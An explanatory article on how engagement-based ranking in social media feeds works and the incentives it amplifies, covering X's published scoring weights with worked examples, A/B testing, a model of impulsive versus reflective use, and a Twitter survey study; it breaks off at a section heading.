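# Engagement Optimisation in Recommender Systems and the Incentives It Amplifies

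## What engagement optimisation is and which incentives it acts on

A recommender system is software that chooses which items each user sees and in what order. Such systems produce the Facebook feed, TikTok's "For You" page, YouTube's suggested videos and Netflix's film suggestions. Engagement optimisation means building or tuning a recommender system so that people react more to what it shows them, by clicking, liking, replying, sharing or continuing to watch. Most large social media platforms rank their feeds mainly this way. Critics say the practice rewards outrage and falsehood and drives political groups apart. Sceptics answer that the feeds mostly show people what they already wanted.

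Some kind of selection is unavoidable. Early social media platforms used a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without ranking them by predicted engagement. By 2016, Instagram users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, according to a company figure cited by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). In a chronological feed, the posts a user sees depend on when they were published, which favours accounts that post often. Narayanan points out that newest-first ordering is also an algorithm, though a very simple one, and that accounts with a large reach tend to gain more reach under it too.

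Amazon and Netflix were recommending products and films by about 2000, but social media companies took up the idea in earnest only in the 2010s. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) dates the switch to 2016 for Instagram and Twitter and to 2021 for Reddit. The paper grew out of a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms, which makes it one of the better public sources on how companies think about ranking.

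### What counts as engagement

Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as an action that a user takes on an item. Their examples include clicks, likes, comments, downvotes and the number of seconds a person spends looking. The action need not express approval, so an angry reply counts as engagement. The definition excludes retention (whether people return to the platform), which companies usually track by counting daily or monthly users. It also excludes people's answers when a platform asks them whether a post was worth their time.

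The phrase "platforms maximise engagement" is ambiguous even so, because a company has objectives at several levels. (An objective is the quantity that people build or tune a system to increase.) Cunningham and colleagues separate four:

- company-wide targets, such as daily users or revenue;
- team goals over six to twelve months, which a team checks against a group of users who never received its new features;
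- the numbers that decide whether a change launches, usually after an experiment of a week or two;
- the terms in the ranking function itself, such as the estimated probability that this user will click on this post.

An executive can truthfully say that the company's goal is long-term satisfaction even if its feed ranks items by predicted clicks and comments. Engagement-based ranking means ordering items by a score built mainly from predicted engagement. The term describes the ranking function rather than the company's goal, and most of the argument about feeds concerns that function.

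### Why companies paid by advertisers chose it

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned nearly 98% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from advertising ($63.06 billion of $64.60 billion), according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Advertising revenue is the number of ads displayed multiplied by the average price of an ad. In that quarter the number rose by 10% and the price by 14%, which together give growth of about 25%, close to the 26% that Meta reported. More time in the app raises the number of ads displayed, since a person who scrolls further passes more ads. Meta's apps have 3.64 billion daily users, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), so small changes in behaviour add up to a lot of money.

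In its quarterly report of April 2026, Meta told investors that the number of its users and their level of engagement "are critical to our success", and that its results depend on keeping people active on products that deliver ads. It also warned that people who do not find the products useful and trustworthy may leave, which gives it a commercial reason to care what users think. Given this incentive, it seems slightly too simple to conclude, as an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, does, that feeds serve advertisers first and users second. But the incentive acts over months and years, while a feed has to pick the next post immediately.

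Engagement is an attractive objective because the system records within moments whether a person reacted to each post it shows. Nobody can measure how showing one post instead of another will affect whether that person is still a user next year. Narayanan treats this difference as the main reason nearly every social media platform settled on engagement. Engagement data is also plentiful. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching 20-second videos and skipping half of them, leaves behind reactions to more than half a million videos. In 2016, YouTube's researchers said they trained their system on what people watched instead of on the thumbs-up button because they had orders of magnitude more data on watching.

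Engagement optimisation also works commercially. Cunningham and colleagues collect experiments in which companies moved some users to a roughly chronological feed. In one at Facebook, time on the site had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In a longer one in 2020, time fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The ranked feeds used many signals besides predicted engagement, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to engagement optimisation, but an advertising company would be reluctant to give up a difference of that size.

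### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of something hard to measure. It stands in for the company's long-run revenue and for the value that a user gets from the feed. The second use assumes that users' behaviour reflects what they value. A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. The two often agree, but they differ for a TikTok user whom Narayanan imagines. This user swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video, enjoying it in the moment and regretting it later. The system records that the user lingered, but not the later regret.

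The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. School league tables in England, for example, ranked schools by how many pupils passed their exams at sixteen with at least a grade C. The easiest way for a school to climb was to coach the pupils on the border between D and C, which did nothing for pupils heading for an A or far below the line. Once schools did this, parents could learn less about the teaching from a rising pass rate.

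Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and uploaders filled the site with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. Clicks had been decent evidence that people wanted a video, but became evidence of an effective thumbnail instead. YouTube then switched to watch time, which is harder to fake but is still a proxy for what people want.

In both examples people adapted to the measure, but a proxy can also stop tracking value when nobody adapts. If software picks the few posts with the highest predicted reactions out of a million existing ones, it will tend to find posts that provoke reactions for reasons other than their worth, because it is selecting from the extreme end. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, fits this pattern. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Among the posts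 with the very highest reach, "bad" answers were more common than average and "good" answers were less common. The analysis could not show that ranking caused this, since people might have spread the same posts without it.

### Incentives that were there before

Publishers competed for attention long before social media feeds existed. When Benjamin Day launched the *New York Sun* in 1833, he charged one cent where most papers cost six, and sold advertisers access to the many readers this attracted. Two years later the *Sun* ran a series of invented reports about life on the moon. In the 1890s Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* and William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* competed for readers with crime, scandal and enormous headlines. After the American warship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in 1898, the *Journal* blamed an enemy within days, before the naval inquiry had reported.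 Historians have argued ever since about how far such papers pushed the United States into war with Spain, and how far they followed a public that was already angry. There is now a similar dispute about how far social media drives public anger and how far it reflects it.

The people who now compete in ranked feeds already had their motives before they joined. Publishers wanted readers, who brought sales and advertising. Politicians wanted attention, and attacking an opponent has always been a good way to get it. Ordinary people wanted approval from friends and strangers. The platforms wanted people's time and the advertising money that comes with it, and would have wanted both with any kind of feed.

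Engagement-based ranking rewards popular content faster and more precisely than newspaper sales did. Hearst could see how many copies of an edition had sold, but had only a rough idea of which story had sold them, and every buyer got the same front page. Someone who posts today can see each post's engagement count within minutes, and the ranking then shows posts with high counts to more people. Narayanan suggests that if one post is just 10% more engaging than another, the advantage can compound until it has a hundred times the audience. That figure is illustrative, not measured, but it shows why a publisher or politician who is mildly inclined to provoke might become more so.

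### The amplification claim and its rival

Put loosely, critics say that engagement optimisation makes bad incentives worse. Testing this claim requires splitting it into three effects, because each needs a different kind of evidence.

Ranking for engagement may show people more of the divisive or misleading posts that already exist than another feed would. Testing this requires a baseline, which is the alternative feed that a researcher compares with the ranked one. Amplification is the extra exposure that content gets relative to that baseline. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, moving users to a chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This counts against the idea that ranked feeds are always worse than unranked ones. However, the researchers add that the ranked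 feeds also contained terms meant to push low-quality material down, so the comparison does not show what ranking for engagement alone would do.

The objective can also reward creators (anyone who posts for an audience, including companies and politicians), who see which posts spread and make more like them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have neglected this effect by asking mainly whether a feed changes its readers' beliefs. If rewards change what creators produce, they change what is available to everyone, including people who read in chronological order. Clementson's piece is a commentary that gives a reason to study creators but doesn't measure the effect. Measuring it would require comparing what the same accounts post before and after a change in the ranking.

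Finally, the objective can change users, whose behaviour then trains the next round of predictions. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, people prefer to click on news that fits their existing leanings and click more on items near the top of the list, and those with more extreme views are more likely to like or share. Each click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and each like or share adds a further amount, η, which the platform chooses. Raising η increases total engagement, but it also moves items endorsed by people at the extremes up the list, where they get more clicks. Accurate news loses readers as a result, an effect the paper calls "crowding-out the truth". This happens in the basic model even though the stock of news items is fixed, so creators need not write anything more sensational. People need not acquire new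 leanings either, because their tendency to click on items near the top is enough. Whether real feeds also alter opinions is a separate and harder question.

The rival claim is that recommender systems mostly pass on existing demand, since people have always preferred gossip and partisan attack to careful reporting, and societies were divided before anyone ranked a feed. Good evidence supports at least part of this. Even on platforms with no ranking algorithm, a user's lower-quality news posts draw more engagement on average than the same user's better ones. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the Covid-19 pandemic, and combined surveys with records of what they did online. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a statistically significant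 decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. In an experiment described in *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (AdNews, 2026), researchers cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months among more than 15,000 users and found no measurable effect on false beliefs, trust in the media or polarisation.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few months of a bad feed fundamentally changes the individual reader. They are much weaker evidence against selection, which the 70% experiment did not contradict, and they provide almost no evidence about creators, who kept posting for everyone else as before. Neither study would detect an effect that appears only when the ranking changes for all users at once, because creators and other people adapt to it.

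A further difficulty for the demand-side view is that what people say they want can differ from what they engage with. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Ranking tweets by stated preferences instead reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, though it possibly also strengthened echo chambers. Both rankings reflect a kind of demand, and the company chooses which kind its feed responds to, so it cannot defend the feed merely by saying that users asked for it. For a related reason, Narayanan attributes most of the familiar problems of social media to algorithms and human nature together, rather than to either alone. The size of the algorithm's contribution is still disputed, as is how much of it would disappear under a different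 objective.

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, cite this case because it needed neither a very capable machine nor a malicious designer. Companies gave software a simple objective and deployed it to billions of people before anyone understood the side effects. As late as 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform company had examined the effects of its own algorithms. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, warns that attempts to align recommender systems with values such as well-being or accuracy usually bring trade-offs and unforeseen consequences. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" is the best-known attempt to have gone wrong.

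## How a feed turns predicted reactions into a ranking

Large social media platforms rank their feeds in much the same way. The software gathers posts that a user might see, removes the ones it should not show, predicts how the user would react to each of the rest, and combines the predictions for each post into a score. It then adjusts the order for variety, displays the top posts, records what the user does, and learns from it. These steps are easiest to study on X, formerly Twitter, because YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook keep their ranking code private.

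Twitter first published part of its code in March 2023. The company, now called X, has since rebuilt the system and published the new version on 20 January 2026, which PPC Land (2026) described in detail. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks. The early releases lacked the weights, the numbers by which the system multiplies each predicted action, so readers could see the form of the score but not which reactions mattered most. X added the weights on 13 August 2026, in a release that made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

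### Gathering and filtering

X cannot run its main model on every post for every user, so methods that need less computation first select a few thousand candidates. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. To find posts from other accounts, X uses one neural network to convert the user's history into a list of numbers and another to do the same for each post. It then selects the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. X also uses SimClusters, an older method that sorts accounts into communities with shared interests. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that SimClusters sorted some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities in the code X published in 2025. A post that none of these methods selects cannot appear in the feed, however high the main model would have scored it.

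Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and in most cases posts more than 48 hours old. X has further rules for spam, abuse and sexual or violent content, which are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Following an author removes 26 of the checks, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code. One of the stricter rules relies on a spam detector that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though it also catches some innocent posts. X can therefore keep showing a post to its author's followers while withholding it from everyone else. This helps explain why some authors see their reach collapse even though none of their posts have been deleted.

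### Predicting what one person will do

Phoenix, the main ranking model, is a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies AI chatbots. It takes a user's past actions and a candidate post, and estimates how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, block its author and so on. The January release had 15 such predictions, and JOPR counted about 60 in August. Some are amounts rather than probabilities, such as the number of seconds the user will spend on the post.

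The estimates come from records of what people did when X showed them earlier posts. If users with a certain kind of history replied to a certain kind of post 3% of the time, a well-trained model will predict a probability near 0.03 that a similar user will reply to a similar post. According to X's documentation, engineers removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, so nobody writes ranking rules about topics or hashtags. If the feed favours political quarrels, the model may have learned that certain users reply to them, without any engineer having decided to promote them.

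Phoenix scores each candidate post independently of the others in its batch. X can therefore store up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and reuse them, which is why a quick refresh often brings back much the same feed.

### The score

X multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

P(action) is the predicted probability that this user will take the action on this post, and Σ is the sum over all the actions.

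In August a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, and a reply or quote (a repost with the user's own comment) 5. Sharing a post by copying its link had a weight of 20, the largest for any common action. Pressing "not interested" had a weight of −43.2, and reporting the post −234. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists these along with many smaller weights, such as 0.05 for opening a photo or video.

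The formula multiplies the weights by probabilities, not by the number of likes or reports a post has received. Some readers therefore erred when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X's developers added a note to the code explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any influence. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the average chance of a report would subtract 47% of what the average chance of a like adds.

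Mass reporting is therefore less powerful than one might expect from the number −234. According to Antipov, X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, and the reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. JOPR adds that coordinated reports could still influence moderation or the training data, which lie outside the formula.

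The list of weights is weaker evidence of X's priorities than it appears, because a weight reflects both how much X values an action and how rare the action is. Copying a link might have a weight of 20 because X values it highly, because few people do it, or both. To separate the two, an outsider would need to know how often users take each action, and X has given only a rough idea of that.

### A worked example

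The probabilities below are invented. Post A is a pleasant photograph and post B is a provocation. Both come from accounts the user follows.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.03 | 0.0150 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.03 | 0.1500 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
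| Quote | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0500 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.0216 | 0.002 | −0.0864 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | −0.0117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0584** | | **0.1269** |

Post B ranks above post A, even though the user is less than a third as likely to like it and four times as likely to press "not interested". Its reply term alone contributes 0.15, more than twice post A's total score.

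The order depends on the reply weight, which somebody at X chose. With a reply weight of 1 instead of 5, A scores 0.0384 and B scores 0.0069, so A comes first. The two posts tie at a reply weight of about 2.26. The order also depends on the user. If someone had only a 0.5% chance of replying to B, B would score 0.0019 at the August weights, far below A. Two people who follow the same accounts can therefore see these posts in opposite orders.

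The example leaves out viewing time, which has a weight of 0.004 per second. Ten expected seconds would add 0.04 to either post's score, a large amount compared with 0.0584. However, JOPR cautions that the actual contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions.

### From score to feed, and back to the model

X adjusts the scores before ranking the posts. It moves negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, below all other scores. It multiplies scores by 0.75 for strangers' posts and for replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. If post B came from a stranger, its score would fall to 0.095, still above post A's.

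X reduces the score of each further post by the same author so that prolific authors don't fill the feed. When n posts by that author already rank higher, the multiplier is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ. The author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and no post drops below 25%. X also balances score against variety, so that ten near-identical posts about a football match do not appear together. The setting that controls this balance runs from 0, where only variety counts, to 1, where only score counts. In August X had it at 0.65.

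These steps push some posts with high predicted engagement down the feed, but they may still increase engagement overall. People might stop scrolling sooner if a feed is repetitive, and a model that scores each post separately cannot account for that.

X selects 50 posts from the ranked list and shows 35, since the last visibility checks remove some. The software that inserts ads can also reorder ordinary posts so that the ads sit next to content advertisers consider safe.

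X then records what the user does and keeps training its model on the results, as Hello AI's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* notes. The records cover only posts that X chose to show. If the model wrongly predicts that nobody will care about an unknown author, X will not show the author's posts and will never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. X therefore occasionally moves a post by a small account up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place to see how people react. In August this applied to authors with fewer than 1,000 followers and posts with fewer than 1,000 views.

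The weights also affect this loop. A high reply weight fills feeds with posts that people are likely to answer, so the next round of training data contains more information about what starts a conversation or a fight, and less about posts that people would have read without replying.

### Earlier formulas

In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, as Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). Twitter changed the weights too often to keep them in the code, so it published them in a separate file, which it had already revised once by the time Narayanan wrote. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* give the main values, which the table compares with those of August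 2026. A dash means that these sources give no separate weight for that action.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the post's author then answers | 75 | – |
| Share by copying the link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (one term for all negative feedback except reports) | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | included in −74 | −58.8 |
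| Block the author | included in −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023 the reply weight was 27 times the like weight, compared with 10 times in August 2026. With the 2023 weights, and leaving out quotes, post A in the example would score 0.09 and post B 0.26. A reply that the author answered had a weight of 75, so a 0.5% chance of one added 0.375 to a post's score, more than all of post B's positive terms combined under the August weights.

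Narayanan welcomed the large penalty for negative feedback, because it lets users improve their feeds by marking what they dislike. He was also glad that Twitter did not appear to predict passive behaviour, such as pausing on a tweet while scrolling, because a feed that optimises for this tends to promote trashy posts that people cannot help looking at. X has since given viewing time its own weight.

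Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by 4 when the viewer followed them and by 2 otherwise. Narayanan explained that the resulting gain in reach could have been smaller or larger than these multipliers, because a score affects reach through a complicated loop between users and the ranking, and that only Twitter could measure it. Bekavac and Mayer found that the multipliers no longer ran in the 2025 code. The ranking model still received the author's subscription status as an input, but the code does not show what effect this had.

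TikTok's formula became public through a leak. In December 2021 Ben Smith of the *New York Times* described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which gave a simplified version:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Each V is a weight, and E(playtime) is how long TikTok expects the user to watch the video. The published version omitted the weights' values. The structure is nearly the same as X's but gives viewing time more prominence, and Facebook used a comparable point system from 2018. Since the platforms use similar formulas, the important differences between their feeds must lie mostly in the weights, the data and what people post.

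### Experiments as a second layer of optimisation

X has kept changing its weights since August. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), an X user called ThePeterMick tracked the changes by reading each release with the help of the AI model Claude. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in the latest release. The first two changes each made the penalty exactly 10% larger and the last made it about 5% larger, which looks like gradual tuning. But the weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty measured in likes has fallen slightly, from 86 to 79. If the other weights stayed the same, post A would now score 0.073 and post B 0.108, so B would still come first but by a smaller margin.

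X has also started labelling posts that push people to reply. According to its description of the label, "predicted replies are not counted" when the system ranks such a post. Without the reply term, post B's score would fall to −0.042 and it would lose easily. ThePeterMick thinks the rule is probably active but could not confirm it because one of the switches is missing from the public code.

Companies commonly choose numbers like these through A/B tests, the short experiments they use to decide whether to launch a change. In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of its product to a random group of users, keeps a comparable group on the old version, and compares what the two groups do.

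This procedure optimises whatever measure the company uses to pick the winners. Suppose a team tries reply weights of 3, 5 and 7 and keeps the one that leads to the most time in the app. Nobody has to believe that a reply is worth exactly 5. The team can run the same test on decisions outside the formula, such as whether the next video starts by itself, how many notifications to send or how large to make the photographs. If the team always keeps the version that people spend longer on, the whole product will gradually get better at holding them. Fifty launches in a year, each adding 0.2% to the time people spend (also invented figures), would add about 10.5% in total.

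A company could remove every engagement prediction from its ranking formula and still optimise for engagement. Suppose it ranked posts by "quality", tested twenty definitions of quality and kept the one that led users to spend the most time on the feed. That definition would partly measure what keeps people scrolling. Short tests make this worse because they miss users who get fed up and leave six months later.

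How far this happens depends on what the company measures in its tests, such as long-term retention, survey responses or the number of complaints. The weights alone do not show whether a team raised the penalty on "not interested" to make the feed more pleasant or because it found that the higher penalty increases use.

X's code shows that the company built its feed for constant testing. Settings can vary between experiment groups, and JOPR found a mechanism that can withhold a fixed share of posts from users for comparison, although its default was zero. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the code, says that engineers could set the weight of a reply that the author answers anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000 in the 2023 system without installing new software.

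### What published code cannot show

The most careful study of X's published code covers the 2025 version, which had about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards from the finished feed, tracing each decision to the component that produced it and checking that the running system still used that component. They found 13 places where the code depended on something X had not released. For example, all 30 ranking weights had a placeholder value of zero. They also found 36 references to missing settings that looked like similar gaps but belonged to abandoned code, which could easily mislead anyone who reads only a few files.

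The August 2026 release, in a separate repository, supplied the missing weights. The trained model is harder to publish, because the probabilities mostly determine a feed and the model learns them from users' behaviour. Narayanan argues that data matters much more than code here. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms will usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm. Twitter could not publish the data or the trained models in 2023 without violating its users' privacy, and that problem remains. In August, X supplied synthetic data and scaled-down versions of Phoenix for outside experiments. Researchers can use these to check how the system works, but not to find out why a particular person saw a particular post.

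Language models also make feeds harder to audit. In the 2025 code, Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, could label posts as "spam", "slop" or "low quality". Bekavac and Mayer could read the rules that acted on some of these labels, but the release did not include Grok's instructions or define the terms. An auditor could see that X removes posts that Grok labels as spam, but could not check how often Grok was wrong or whose posts it tended to mislabel.

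Live experiments also make it difficult to speak of a single algorithm. If X is testing three reply weights today, three groups of users have different feeds, and the published file may describe only one of them. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that platforms release the values used in each experiment, mark which parts of the code are in use, and update the public version whenever the live one changes.

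Better disclosure of this kind would show how a feed computes its ranking, but not how the ranking affects people. A reply weight of 5 instead of 1 might make the posts in a feed angrier or just more sociable, depending on what its users tend to reply to.

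## Why people react to things they do not value

People often react to things they value, such as a friend's photographs or a useful article, but they also scroll out of habit, slow down to look at a car crash, and reply to strangers to tell them they are wrong. In interviews for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, teenagers described engaging with posts out of curiosity, worry or disagreement, or to support someone, and then getting more of the same kind.

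Some of these reactions are lapses of judgement, as when a person who meant to check one message is still scrolling an hour later and wishes they had stopped. Others are deliberate, but it is a mistake to treat them as requests for more. A doctor who corrects a false claim about vaccines may be glad to have done so, but does not want ten more to correct.

### A model of two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of the lapses. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps in a bowl. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right, although the bowl would have looked just as empty.

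In the model, each user has a reflective self, who has some idea of how long a visit should last, and an impulsive self, who only wants the next item. Posts arrive one at a time. While the reflective self is interested, each post is worth v̄ on average. For each post, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. After each post, the reflective self still wants to continue with probability q. Once the reflective self wants to stop, the user leaves unless the latest post has caught the impulsive self, which happens with probability p. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

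A visit therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p). The unwanted posts bring the reflective self no value but still take up time:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit of a visit would be negative, the reflective self keeps the user off the platform altogether.

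As an invented example, suppose that W is 1, v̄ is 1.5 and q is 0.9. The user then wants to see ten posts on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens if the company makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
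| 0.833 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions get 50% longer while the benefit falls from 5 to 0. The company could also have reached a session length of 14 by improving its posts. If p stayed at 0.5 and the reflective self remained interested for 13 posts instead of 10, the net benefit would be 5.5 instead of 1. A company that records only session length cannot distinguish these two cases, because the length is 14 in both.

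The last row shows what Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Every increase in moreishness lengthens the sessions until the user suddenly quits the platform. They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. This is at least consistent with the experiments they cite, in which people who temporarily gave up social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

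Moreish content isn't always bad in the model, because a gripping post may also be a better one. Suppose that raising p from 0 to 0.5 also raises the average value of a post from 1.5 to 1.7. The net benefit then increases from 5 to 6 as sessions grow from 10 to 11 posts. If p rises further and value keeps rising with it at the same rate, the net benefit falls, reaching zero when sessions are almost 19 posts long. Welfare therefore rises with engagement only up to a point, and data on session length doesn't show where that point is.

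The company in this model has no advertisers and wants only to make its users happy. It fails because it assumes that whatever people do reflects what they want. A charity that re-ranked the feed using the same behavioural data would make the same mistake. Advertising can make the problem worse, but removing it would not solve it.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that users correctly predict how a typical visit will go, so no user in it is worse off on average than if they had stayed away. Real people may misjudge this for years. The model also leaves out habit, so a long session today does not change what a user in the model wants tomorrow. The values of p and q on an actual platform are unknown, so the model shows that longer use can accompany lower welfare, but not how often it does.

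### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Smitha Milli and colleagues looked for the gap on Twitter by asking people about the tweets that the ranking picked for them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It copied the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based feed, covering the screen so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that each person followed. They used this chronological feed as the baseline to account for some people choosing to follow angry accounts.

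Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order. They judged the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether the tweet was political. If it was, they also judged its leaning and whether it expressed hostility towards the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. People could take part up to four times, and the final data contained 1,730 completed surveys.

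The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD), which here measure how much chronological feeds varied from person to person.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
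| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Readers' own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

In the ranked feeds, 62% of political tweets expressed some anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds. The share of all tweets that were hostile to the other side was also higher in the ranked feeds, at about 11.6% compared with 8.5%. Readers reported more of every emotion the survey asked about, including happiness, when they read the ranked feed. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since Twitter chose its algorithm partly by testing whether people came back.

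The difference in what people wanted was smaller than some summaries suggest. With "yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, political tweets averaged 0.52 in the chronological feeds and 0.47 in the ranked ones, so users wanted most of the political tweets they got from either feed. It is still surprising that Twitter's political choices pleased people slightly less than the newest tweets did, since it could choose from a huge pool using a model trained on each user's past behaviour. For tweets in general, its choices did slightly better. Yet in Twitter's internal tests people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent would have been a misleading measure of how much better users thought it was.

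Some of the difference may not come from ranking for engagement. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, making up roughly 8% of the tweets in that sample, and 151 times in the chronological ones. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. News agencies and newspapers took up far more of the chronological feeds than of the ranked ones because they post so often, so some of the contrast in tone is between news organisations and other accounts.

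About 77% of the participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and they were younger than American Twitter users overall. But the ranked feed raised partisanship and hostility for right-leaning participants too. Milli and colleagues also had the AI model GPT-4 judge the tweets, in case readers were misjudging authors they disliked, and got similar results. Participants rated each tweet immediately after reading it, so the ratings do not show whether the effects on readers last.

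### Ranking by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different feed by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. They had not planned this exploratory analysis in detail beforehand, and nobody used the resulting feed.

Compared with Twitter's ranking, the simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulated feed also did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking.

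So people said they wanted less hostility, mainly towards people like themselves. Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion instead of politics. In that research, ranking by engagement gave people more content from their own group, and ranking by stated preference gave them less. One explanation is that favouring one's own race is often a reflex that people reject when they think about it, whereas many people endorse favouring their own party.

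The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated this drawback. Engagement-based ranking had picked about half of them, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to choose from. With thousands of candidates, a feed based on stated preferences might include tweets from the other side that the user is happy to read.

### Replies and values on X

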